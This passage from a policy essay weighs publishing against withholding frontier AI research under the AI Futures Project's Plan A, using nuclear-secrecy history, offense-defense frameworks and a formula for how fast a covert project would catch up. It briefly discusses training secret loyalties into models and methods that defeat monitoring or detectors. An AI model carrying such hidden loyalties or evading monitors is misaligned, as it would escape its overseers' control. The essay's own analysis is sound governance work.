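The team favors publishing because it judges bad regulation to be a greater danger than covert projects. Regulators would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which new methods to allow and when a risk is worth taking. If the research were secret, the only outside experts who understood it would work for the regulated companies. Rival companies could check each other's work, but all of them would be biased against industry-wide rules.

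One team member has estimated how much good decisions matter. He sees a 95% chance of a great future after a well-executed ten-year version of Plan A, 50% after a ten-year slowdown that only caps computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. The 95% estimate depends on the plan going as written, which is the main thing a critic would dispute. Kokotajlo estimated in the 80,000 Hours interview that even with Plan A there would be roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe.

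The team thinks covert projects would be manageable because they would have so few chips. It estimates that China, if it started a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting clear evidence, with a median of about 0.5%. Alexander reports that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% hidden, close to the top of that range. In one branch of the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100e in 2029, out of 200 million in the world. That share is tiny, but it is nearly as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate of everything smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

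How long such a project would take depends on how much chips matter to AI research. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. About half the world's chips would be doing AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project would have. If the same relationship holds across that 200-fold gap, the covert project would go about 60 times slower. An intelligence explosion that would take everyone else three months would take the covert project about 15 years, or 4.5 to 30 years using the ends of the 80% range. Alexander likewise reports that the team expects a covert project to need more than a decade.

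That is only partly reassuring. The same team member who gave Plan A a 95% chance of a great future also saw a risk of around 20% that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough that everyone would have to respond. He thought the deal was more likely to break down, citing a colleague's estimate of a 50% chance of serious decline within ten years. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain, according to the project's list of open questions.

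### Growing with chips instead of methods

If publication gives covert projects most new methods, one remedy is to develop fewer of them. The plan therefore has companies improve their models mainly by adding computing power, because covert projects can copy published methods but can't copy chips. Extra chips would also let companies use safer methods that need more computing power, such as having models reason in readable English instead of in numbers that nobody can follow.

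The governments would agree to ban some kinds of research and steer the rest toward improvements that don't spread easily, such as very large collections of training tasks, software that works well only on particular chips, and methods that help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past progress came from methods of the last kind, which seems to support this approach. But the covert project in the scenario would be large enough to use nearly any method that worked for a legal company. At the speed assumed in MIRI's treaty, a covert project with 500,000 H100e in one cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in a little over two days.

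It is also unclear how well governments could hold methods back. The project lists as an open question how much software progress would slow if regulators limited only large experiments. If the answer is "not much", it says, they might need to limit total computing power. Barnett's evidence suggests that progress would not slow much. Plan A would at least make a ban easier to enforce on legal developers than MIRI's treaty would, because everyone could see what they were working on. But the team rules out surveillance of individual researchers, so somebody working outside the research sites on a few chips would face less scrutiny than under the treaty.

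### What evaluators can't see now

The best evidence for openness comes from Ajeya Cotra, who has tried to judge AI companies' safety without it. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and in May 2026 published a report on the risk that companies could lose control of their AI systems. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes how hard the information was to get.

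OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. METR had to justify each thing it wanted to publish by showing that it was closely connected to the risk of a model acting against its developers' wishes. It therefore had to decide on its argument, and write questions to match, before it had seen the evidence. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in a form that people can't read, and all four companies said theirs did not. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact whatever they liked.

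For months, only a handful of people at METR could discuss what they had learned. In an earlier exercise, one employee tested a company's defenses from the inside for three weeks and had to avoid giving it away in meetings with his own manager. Once METR could talk to other experts, they raised points it hadn't thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

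Cotra shows convincingly that evaluators need more access than they have, but not all her examples require publication. Filtered transparency would let auditors read everything inside a research site, so they could ask open-ended questions and follow up on surprises. It wouldn't let them think out loud with anyone who might help, which was the source of the ideas METR had missed. Cotra expects a more limited system based on outside auditors and thinks it could go "really far", though she warns that anything less than full openness would make AI systems harder to trust.

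Publication could also make some safety research worse. A company that can't keep results private may avoid tests that would embarrass it, a problem the team calls "safety theater". It would also have less reason to pay for safety research that its competitors could use for free. The team suggests large public subsidies, or temporary patents on safety methods.

### Racing, cheating and power

A company that must share every discovery has less to gain from making one. The team's example is models that reason in a form people can't read, which many researchers think would be dangerous. Each company now has a reason to explore such models in case a rival does so first. If everyone could see all the research, no company could surprise the others, and one that took the risk would lose its advantage as soon as it succeeded.

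The history of AI gives some reason to doubt that publishing research would slow it down. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that the field advanced mostly because researchers gave their ideas away, and that Google published the transformer, which its competitors then built on. DeepSeek has also kept inventing methods while publishing them. The AI Futures Project concedes that many researchers would want to make discoveries even without profit, and that companies would still gain from improvements that enlarged the whole industry. Openness might weaken the race between companies without slowing research much, and it could even speed research up by letting everyone build on each other's work. The plan therefore needs its legal limits on new methods.

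Openness should do more to expose cheating at declared sites. A company could slip a forbidden training run past a few overworked auditors by guessing what they would check, but it couldn't predict what thousands of outsiders, many of them employed by its competitors, would look for in the logs. The logs would also make it harder to train secret loyalties into a model, such as a hidden willingness to obey the company's chief executive over the government that bought it. The team says that total research transparency "basically kills this threat". That seems too strong, because data can shape a model's behavior as much as code can, and no person can inspect the weights or the sealed part of the training data. A covert project also wouldn't post its logs.

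The team also hopes that publication will keep power from concentrating in one or two companies. If the best methods are public, more companies in more countries can catch up. But Pilz and colleagues' model shows that a method everyone shares leaves the ratio of their computing power unchanged. In the scenario, the spread of power also depends on a large shift in who has the chips, and publication alone would spread power much less. The United States' share of the world's AI computing power falls from about 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20% and the rest of the world's from 12% to 45%.

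Some critics think the plan would concentrate power in governments instead. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that almost all AI use would run through data centers that governments could physically access. Customers could use some models under a promise that nobody would store their requests, but only on a limited number of chips, and the critic saw little to stop a government from breaking the promise. If businesses and politicians depended on AI for advice, a government could read nearly everything that mattered. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have leading models and the public would know less about them. He also said the plan would still work reasonably well with far more private use.

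### A discovery that reaches everyone at once

The scenario includes an example of what could go wrong. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job from a small amount of data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice at once. The method would be very valuable, but it would also undermine testing before release, because the model could keep changing afterward. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents argue and eventually agree to a ban.

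By then, any covert project would have read about it. The scenario itself says the method would be "a huge gift" to such projects. A ban would usefully stop law-abiding companies from developing it further, but it might leave the covert project as the only one working on it. Publishing a method before deciding whether to ban it gives up the chance to keep it from evaders for even a few months. Under the filtered option, regulators could review a discovery first and publish it if they found it harmless, but they would make that first decision with less outside advice.

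The same critic objects that the deal has no procedure for such decisions beyond the presidents bargaining and threatening each other. Kokotajlo answered that the team had debated how much structure to propose, would welcome a better idea, and thought that even informal bargaining with open research would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but slow bargaining does more harm when the method is already public.

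The most worrying discovery would be a new kind of AI that needs few chips. The reader who brought up the transformer argued that open research would probably produce one that could be superhuman on modest hardware. He wanted governments to limit advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and to make sharing it a serious crime. He saw slower research as the main benefit.

Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but said he was open to a stricter plan if there was enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such a method. Each could then run it secretly on a few chips, so the deal would hold only if both were too frightened of the technology to use it. The objector agreed that this would still be very bad. He thought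 it would probably lead to human extinction within three years, though this was slightly less likely than if everyone had the method.

Secrecy would therefore only delay the spread of a new kind of AI that needs little computing power, though if it slowed research it might also delay the discovery itself. Defenders of Plan A think big jumps that work with little computing power have been rare, and the record supports them so far. But the team's reassuring estimates of how slowly a covert project would progress assume that no such jump will happen. Another reader pointed out that such a jump could make those estimates badly wrong. By one estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what one H100 can do. If somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, a covert project with 1.5 million H100e, the reader's figure for the team's median before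 allowing for detection, could run more than a million human-level minds.

### Chips that pile up

The plan limits the damage from publication by having companies grow by adding chips, but this buildup is also dangerous. Tom Davidson explains the danger in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, comparing the new data centers to firewood that people stack in a city while a fire burns outside the gates.

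In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and roughly 100-fold again by 2040. Davidson uses the team's estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would go 25 times faster than without the deal, so what would have taken a year would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would go about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

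Under the plan, companies may study a new method but must publish it, and governments may then forbid anyone to use it. Over the years, this would create a public collection of powerful forbidden methods. A country that abandoned the deal could immediately start using all of them on its enormous stock of chips. MIRI's treaty is meant to avoid this problem by preventing both the discovery of such methods and the use of the chips.

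The team proposes making the new chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, each within easy reach of the other's forces. The chips would also need regular messages from the rival country to keep working. If either side cheated, the other could shut down or bomb its data centers, and both would go back to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

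Davidson doubts that this would work. A government would have to detect the cheating within days, destroy the data centers before the cheater could defend them or copy out the results, and be willing to lose its own data centers in return. He worries most about the last of these, because by the 2030s those chips, and the factories and robots that depend on them, would make up most of the physical economy. A president who was unsure about the evidence might hesitate, and a delay of a few days could be too long.

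He would instead start by freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. If that proved unsafe, governments could add chips later, whereas getting rid of valuable data centers would be very hard. But he acknowledges software progress would probably leak to covert projects, and suggests improving security and using methods that run badly on a covert project's hardware. In its list of further work, the AI Futures Project says limiting computing power instead of methods would be easier to enforce, and asks others to work out such a plan in detail.

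This disagreement matters for publication because a covert project gains fairly little from reading everyone's research if most progress comes from chips. If most progress comes from software, as in Davidson's version, publication gives the project most of what is new. The argument for total research transparency therefore depends on building up the chips that Davidson thinks would make a breakdown so dangerous.

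### Whether anyone would agree

The leading AI companies would have to give up secrets worth a lot of money, and the team expects them and much of the American government to object. The companies might also have a legal claim to compensation. In one variant, they would publish their methods as patents, so competitors could read the methods but would need a license to use them for some years. That would protect the companies' income, but an evader already breaking the law wouldn't pay for a license.

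The United States would also lose much of its lead. Davidson fears that Plan A would let China catch up in both chips and methods, so that if the deal then collapsed, China might win the race and its leader might rule the world. He doesn't consider this decisive, because he thinks the plan would reduce the risk of AI taking over by more than it would raise this one. China might not want the deal either. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that a confident country about eight months behind, and ahead in many other industries, may see no need for such intrusive inspections. Kokotajlo answered that whichever country is falling behind has more reason to sign. That may be right about a slowdown, but publishing research would mostly be a concession by the leading country, which already has less reason to sign.

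Talks between the two governments are possible. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a coming meeting between the two presidents, and it doesn't rule out an agreement to slow down. But agreeing to publish nearly all frontier research would be a much bigger step.

Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events, telling 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He reasons that Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. Total research transparency would fit badly with that first stage, since American companies would be publishing everything while Chinese companies could still keep their best methods secret.

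Dean and Larsen (2026), two members of the team, also make a much narrower proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log all their computing work and publish how they divide it. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing used to make AI more capable from 66% to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. They think strict auditing could keep the error in such figures to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. An evader would learn almost nothing from these disclosures about how to train a model, but an evaluator like Cotra would also learn little about it.

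## What the cases share, where AI differs, and a worked example

MIRI's treaty borrows from the American rules on nuclear secrets, while Plan A would publish almost everything. The more closely AI resembles nuclear technology, the more the nuclear cases can help in choosing between them.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Released or withheld | What the evader lacked | Delay from secrecy | What openness bought |
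|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth Report, 1945 | Released which routes to bomb material had worked, withheld how to follow them | Uranium and heavy industry (Soviet Union) | No estimate | An account for voters, and a clear boundary for project workers |
| Reprocessing methods, 1956–57 | Released nearly all the chemistry and technology | A reactor and heavy water, until Canada and the United States supplied them (India) | None, because the methods were public. Secrecy might have cost India some years of research | Help for American industry and some goodwill abroad |
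| Gas centrifuge, from 1960 | Early work already public, later designs withheld | Skilled engineers and good parts (countries with little industry) | Two to three years for more industrial countries, by a contractor's forecast | Exchange of results among Western laboratories |
| Hydrogen bomb article, 1979 | Withheld by court order, then released | An atomic bomb and a huge industrial program | About half a year for the article, no known effect on any country | A public argument about nuclear secrecy |
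| Iraq's enrichment program, 1981–91 | An abandoned method mostly public, a rival method partly secret | Reliable parts and trained staff | Unknown, but Iraq never got the partly secret method to work | Very little, because inspectors had dismissed the public method |
| Chinese AI developers, 2022–26 | American companies withheld their best methods, Chinese companies published many | The best chips | Less than seven months on average | Methods that researchers everywhere could build on |
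| Cryptography findings, 2026 | Companies announced the weaknesses and withheld the methods | Probably a good enough AI model | Not yet known | A warning to replace old encryption |

In the nuclear cases, the evader's biggest shortage was usually something it couldn't get from a document, so withholding a paper for a year wouldn't necessarily have delayed a bomb by a year.

Governments also revealed a lot without publishing any methods. Outsiders learned from the bombing of Hiroshima, and later from the lawsuit against *The Progressive*, that there was something worth looking for.

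Most of the delays in the table are guesses, and the choice of cases probably makes secrecy look less useful than it was. Historians mostly study programs that made progress. A government that looked into enriching uranium, couldn't find out how to begin and dropped the idea may have left no record. The choice of cases could also make secrecy look more useful than it was, since the table would omit an evader that used a published method and never got caught.

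The figure for Chinese developers may already be outdated. According to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks, though not in hacking.

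### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear material stayed scarce however much reprocessing chemistry the United States published, because reading the papers did not give a country plutonium. Publishing a better training method, by contrast, weakens chip controls because it reduces the number of chips an evader needs.

The centrifuge is the closest nuclear parallel, because it also let an evader use a smaller plant. But a centrifuge plant still needed uranium, and the basic machine hardly changed for decades, whereas AI methods seem to improve severalfold every year.

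AI methods are also easier to copy and use. India took about three years to build its separation plant, even with published methods. An AI developer can download code and run it the same day on chips it already has. The code also contains some of the kind of skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought weapons designers could learn only from each other, though large training runs still need experienced engineers.

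Another difference is that the Manhattan Project's secrets belonged to the government, which could decide what to release because it knew what it had. Private companies hold most of the important AI methods, and officials may not know that a particular method exists. The companies also choose what to withhold for commercial reasons, so a regime can't assume that the methods they now keep secret are the dangerous ones. A company might guard a harmless method that makes its chatbot cheaper to run, and publish one that has no commercial use but would be very useful to an evader.

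Finally, people trying to make AI safe need many of the same methods as people trying to evade the rules. Inspectors need to know how efficient training has become to decide how small a cluster to worry about. Safety researchers need to know how developers built a model to judge what might go wrong with it. Nuclear inspectors also needed to understand reprocessing plants, but they could learn about them in confidence, and the public didn't need the chemistry to know that plutonium was dangerous. With AI, even experts disagree about which systems are dangerous, so keeping methods secret does more harm.

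### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

AI researchers argued about publication in 2019, after OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the full model. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker before telling the public.

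OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. A University of Washington team built a fake-news generator called Grover and published the code. They reasoned that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed one to study. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of GPT-2. One of them objected to OpenAI's delay of several months, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month.

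Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against assuming that AI works like computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the maker can write a fix within weeks that removes the flaw completely and installs automatically. Locks are harder to fix. When a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, one building at a time.

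Their most extreme example is uranium enrichment research in the 1960s. A centrifuge blueprint might have helped India or Pakistan build a bomb, but it wouldn't have helped them build better shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe compare fields like these by asking how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the method anyway or heard about it from other attackers. They also gain little if they can't use it, because they don't understand the research or lack other things it requires. The same is true of defenders, but their gain also depends on how many people start working on a defense after publication, whether a good defense exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

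The attackers who gain most from a publication are those who can use a method but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". India was roughly in this zone for reprocessing. The Soviet Union was mostly above it when the Smyth Report came out, because its spies had already supplied better information, and Libya was below it for centrifuges. Who gains also depends on what is published, since a scientific idea helps skilled groups most, code helps less skilled ones, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

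For AI, the zone also depends on how many chips a group has. A state's hidden project might have researchers who could understand any paper but too few chips to repeat the experiments in it.

Scientists often defend publication by saying that someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this defense, because nobody would hold back if everyone relied on it. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is good advice for a scientist, but a government can't make decisions for countries it doesn't govern. An American regime would have to consider whether a Chinese company was about to publish the same method.

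Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. Their main reason is that AI often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices.

Chip controls are hard to patch too, because a regime can't quickly lower its limits or find more of the hidden chips. But Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately limit their framework to security, leaving out economic and scientific benefits. They mention only briefly that openness helps outsiders hold companies to account, which is the main argument for Plan A.

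### Bostrom on openness and close races

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if developers promptly released their code and published their algorithms and scientific ideas. He wrote when most leading companies still published much of their work. He worried mainly that openness would leave competitors closer together in the race to build superintelligence.

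If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front. Suppose the leader needs six months to finish a safety mechanism, or has a safe design that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. It can accept the delay or the slower design if it has a comfortable lead, but if several rivals are close behind, it would probably lose the lead to someone less careful. Bostrom thought this closer competition mattered more than openness's effect on the overall speed of progress, because he expected that effect to be modest.

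He also saw benefits in openness. Developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because tests of ability give clearer feedback. Outsiders might correct that bias and care more about the public good. Openness would also make it harder for one company to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

Effective chip controls would weaken Bostrom's main objection. A lawful developer with 200 times as many chips as a hidden rival would stay well ahead even if both used the same methods, and an agreement between governments could let all the lawful developers pause together. But if the agreement broke down, companies that had shared their methods for years would begin a new race differing only in their chips and data. This is a problem for Plan A, whose supporters expect such agreements to be fragile.

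Bostrom's analysis also suggests when a small group might win. If chips are the main obstacle, governments and rich companies stay in control even when methods are shared, because they can buy the most chips. If chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing, a small group that can read everyone else's work needs to add only that idea, so openness would make its success more likely.

A rule that forces companies to publish might slow research by making discoveries less profitable. Bostrom could not say whether this effect would outweigh the faster exchange of ideas. He notes that a company can still profit from a published idea if it owns something the idea makes more valuable, as a mining company profits from a new way to reach its own ore. Similarly, an AI company that owns a lot of chips can profit from a more efficient training method even if the method is published. Compulsory publication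 might therefore do little to discourage the research that could most weaken chip controls.

Bostrom's view of openness depended on what was shared and when. He considered sharing safety techniques clearly good as long as it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a project's goals and governance. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. He worried most about sharing algorithms and code in the final stages of a race. Sharing them years earlier might do little harm, because the information would spread before the final stages anyway. A company could therefore start open and become secretive later, but then its early openness would not be a believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

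### Three kinds of method

These arguments suggest that a regime should sort methods by what they do before deciding who may see them. The case for publication is strongest for safety and verification methods, such as tests for dangerous behavior and ways of checking what a data center is computing. Many people can use and improve these methods, and an evader gains little from most of them. Rival governments are also more likely to trust a monitoring system if outside experts have tried to break it, as they have with encryption.

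There are exceptions. The Grover team filtered its generator's fake articles through a detector and found that the ones that got past were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe take this as a reason not to make detectors freely available. An inspectorate might publish the general design of a monitoring system but keep the exact settings secret. Some safety research also makes models more capable, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and a regime would have to judge that part like any other advance.

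General methods for improving efficiency are the hardest to classify, because evaders, lawful developers and inspectors can all use them. If inspectors saw the full method and the public saw only a redacted account, outsiders could check whether the limits were keeping up with efficiency gains, but not whether the method was safe.

How much a regime loses by publishing an efficiency gain also depends on what lawful developers may do with it. The same paper could be worth publishing under Plan A, which lets them use approved methods, but not under MIRI's cap, which leaves them little use for it.

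Methods that mainly serve to defeat monitoring have the weakest case for immediate publication, since lawful developers have little use for them. Computer security practice is a better guide here. If the people who run the monitoring system can fix the weakness, whoever finds it should tell them first and publish after the repair. If they can't fix it, as with master keys, publication mostly helps evaders. This is harder to apply to an agreement between rivals, because each government helps run the monitoring and might also want to cheat. Telling only one government would give it an advantage, while telling both would let each evade the other's inspectors until somebody repaired the system.

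Many methods will not fit neatly into one group. Training across scattered sites could let universities pool their chips, but also let an evader avoid building a large data center. Researchers have already published much about it, so withholding a new paper might achieve less than finding another way to detect such training.

### How long a covert project would need

A rough calculation shows how much secrecy about efficiency gains might delay an evader. Take the covert project in the AI 2040 scenario, which has 500,000 H100e, while lawful developers use about 100 million for open research. The project has 1/200 of their computing power. If it never gets another chip, it can match what they could do on the first day only by making its methods 200 times as efficient. The time this takes is

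years = ln 200 / (f × ln g + ln r)

Here g is the factor by which the lawful developers' methods improve each year, and f is the share of that improvement that leaks to the covert project. The project's own research multiplies its efficiency by r each year, so r = 1 means the project discovers nothing on its own. The natural logarithm, ln, turns yearly multiplication into addition.

Suppose lawful methods become three times as efficient each year, 67% of the improvement leaks, and the project does no research of its own. Its efficiency then multiplies by 3^0.67, or about 2.1, each year and has grown 200-fold after a little over seven years. The table uses the AI Futures Project's leakage estimates for its three options.

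| Lawful developers' yearly gain (g) | Project's own yearly gain (r) | Total research transparency (67% leaks) | Filtered transparency (47%) | Algorithmic security (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | None | 7 years | 10 years | 34 years |
| 3× | 1.3× | 5.3 years | 6.8 years | 12.7 years |
| 1.3× | 1.3× | 12 years | 14 years | 18 years |
| 10× | None | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 16 years |

Filtered transparency gains about three years over full publication if methods improve threefold a year and the project does no research. If the project improves its own methods by 30% a year, the gain falls to a year and a half. Algorithmic security gains much more time but gives up much more openness.

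Slowing lawful research can delay the project about as much as hiding that research. If the project improves its own methods by 1.3× a year, it needs 12 years when lawful methods also improve by 1.3× a year and companies publish them. It needs slightly longer under algorithmic security when lawful methods improve by 3× a year. In the slower case, filtered transparency adds less than two years, because there is less to leak. This supports Plan A's idea of limiting new methods and publishing the rest, but only if governments can slow the research that much.

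### How the calculation could mislead

The seven-year figure is the time a project would need to match lawful developers' starting point. Those developers would keep improving, so the project would still be far behind them when it reached that level. It might then be harmless if the danger comes from having the best AI. If the starting point is already dangerous, the project would become dangerous after seven years. If danger begins at ten times that level of effective compute, it would take about ten years.

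The 200-fold gap may also be an overestimate, because it compares the project with all the chips doing open research, and no company would use them all to train one model. If the largest training run used a tenth of them and the project used all of its own chips, the gap would be 20-fold. The project would then need about four years under full publication and six under filtered transparency, still assuming threefold progress and no research of its own.

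The project could also have more chips. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments might fail to find 1.5% of chips, which would be 3 million H100e in this scenario. The gap would then be 33-fold, and the project would need a little under five years with full publication. Plan A's team expects a covert project to need more than a decade, but that estimate is for a full intelligence explosion under the plan's limits on research, not for matching an existing level of capability.

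Hardware won't stay fixed for decades either. Under algorithmic security, a project that did no research would need 34 years with a fixed stock of chips. If smugglers increased that stock by a fifth each year, it would need 16. If instead a tenth of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, it would need more than a century. Such long estimates change a lot with small changes in the assumptions, because the project progresses so slowly.

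The project's own rate of progress, 1.3× a year, is only an illustration. The project would probably discover something, since researchers found many past methods with little computing power and AI models can now do much of the research. If its own methods improved 2× a year while lawful methods improved 3×, it would need 3.7 years with full publication and 6.3 with algorithmic security, so even very strict secrecy would delay it by less than three years.

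On the other hand, running many AI researchers may help less than one would expect from their number. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes a July 2026 report by Phil Trammell, who argues that progress could depend on how well the researchers can divide up the work and combine the results. The project would also discover for itself some of the methods it would have learned from leaks. The formula counts these discoveries twice, so its time estimates are too short.

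The lawful developers' rate of progress is uncertain and may depend on the size of the training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes it doesn't, because there is too little data to test this properly. Epoch AI calculates that the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imply a gain of 2.23× a year for runs of about 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, a project with no research of its own would need 10 years with full publication and 14 with filtered transparency.

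The assumption about leaks is probably the least realistic. The formula treats 14% leakage as if the project received 14% of each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, and never learned the rest. Real progress is less even. If two methods produce most of a decade's gain, how much the project gains depends largely on whether those two leak.

Secrets also tend to get out eventually. Suppose the project learned every method a year after the lawful developers did. If efficiency tripled each year and the project did no research of its own, it would take 5.8 years to become 200 times as efficient: 4.8 years of progress plus the one-year delay. If every method stayed secret for two years instead, it would take 6.8 years. The centrifuge and the Chinese AI models fit this pattern better than one in which most methods stay secret permanently, so the 34-year estimate is the least trustworthy.
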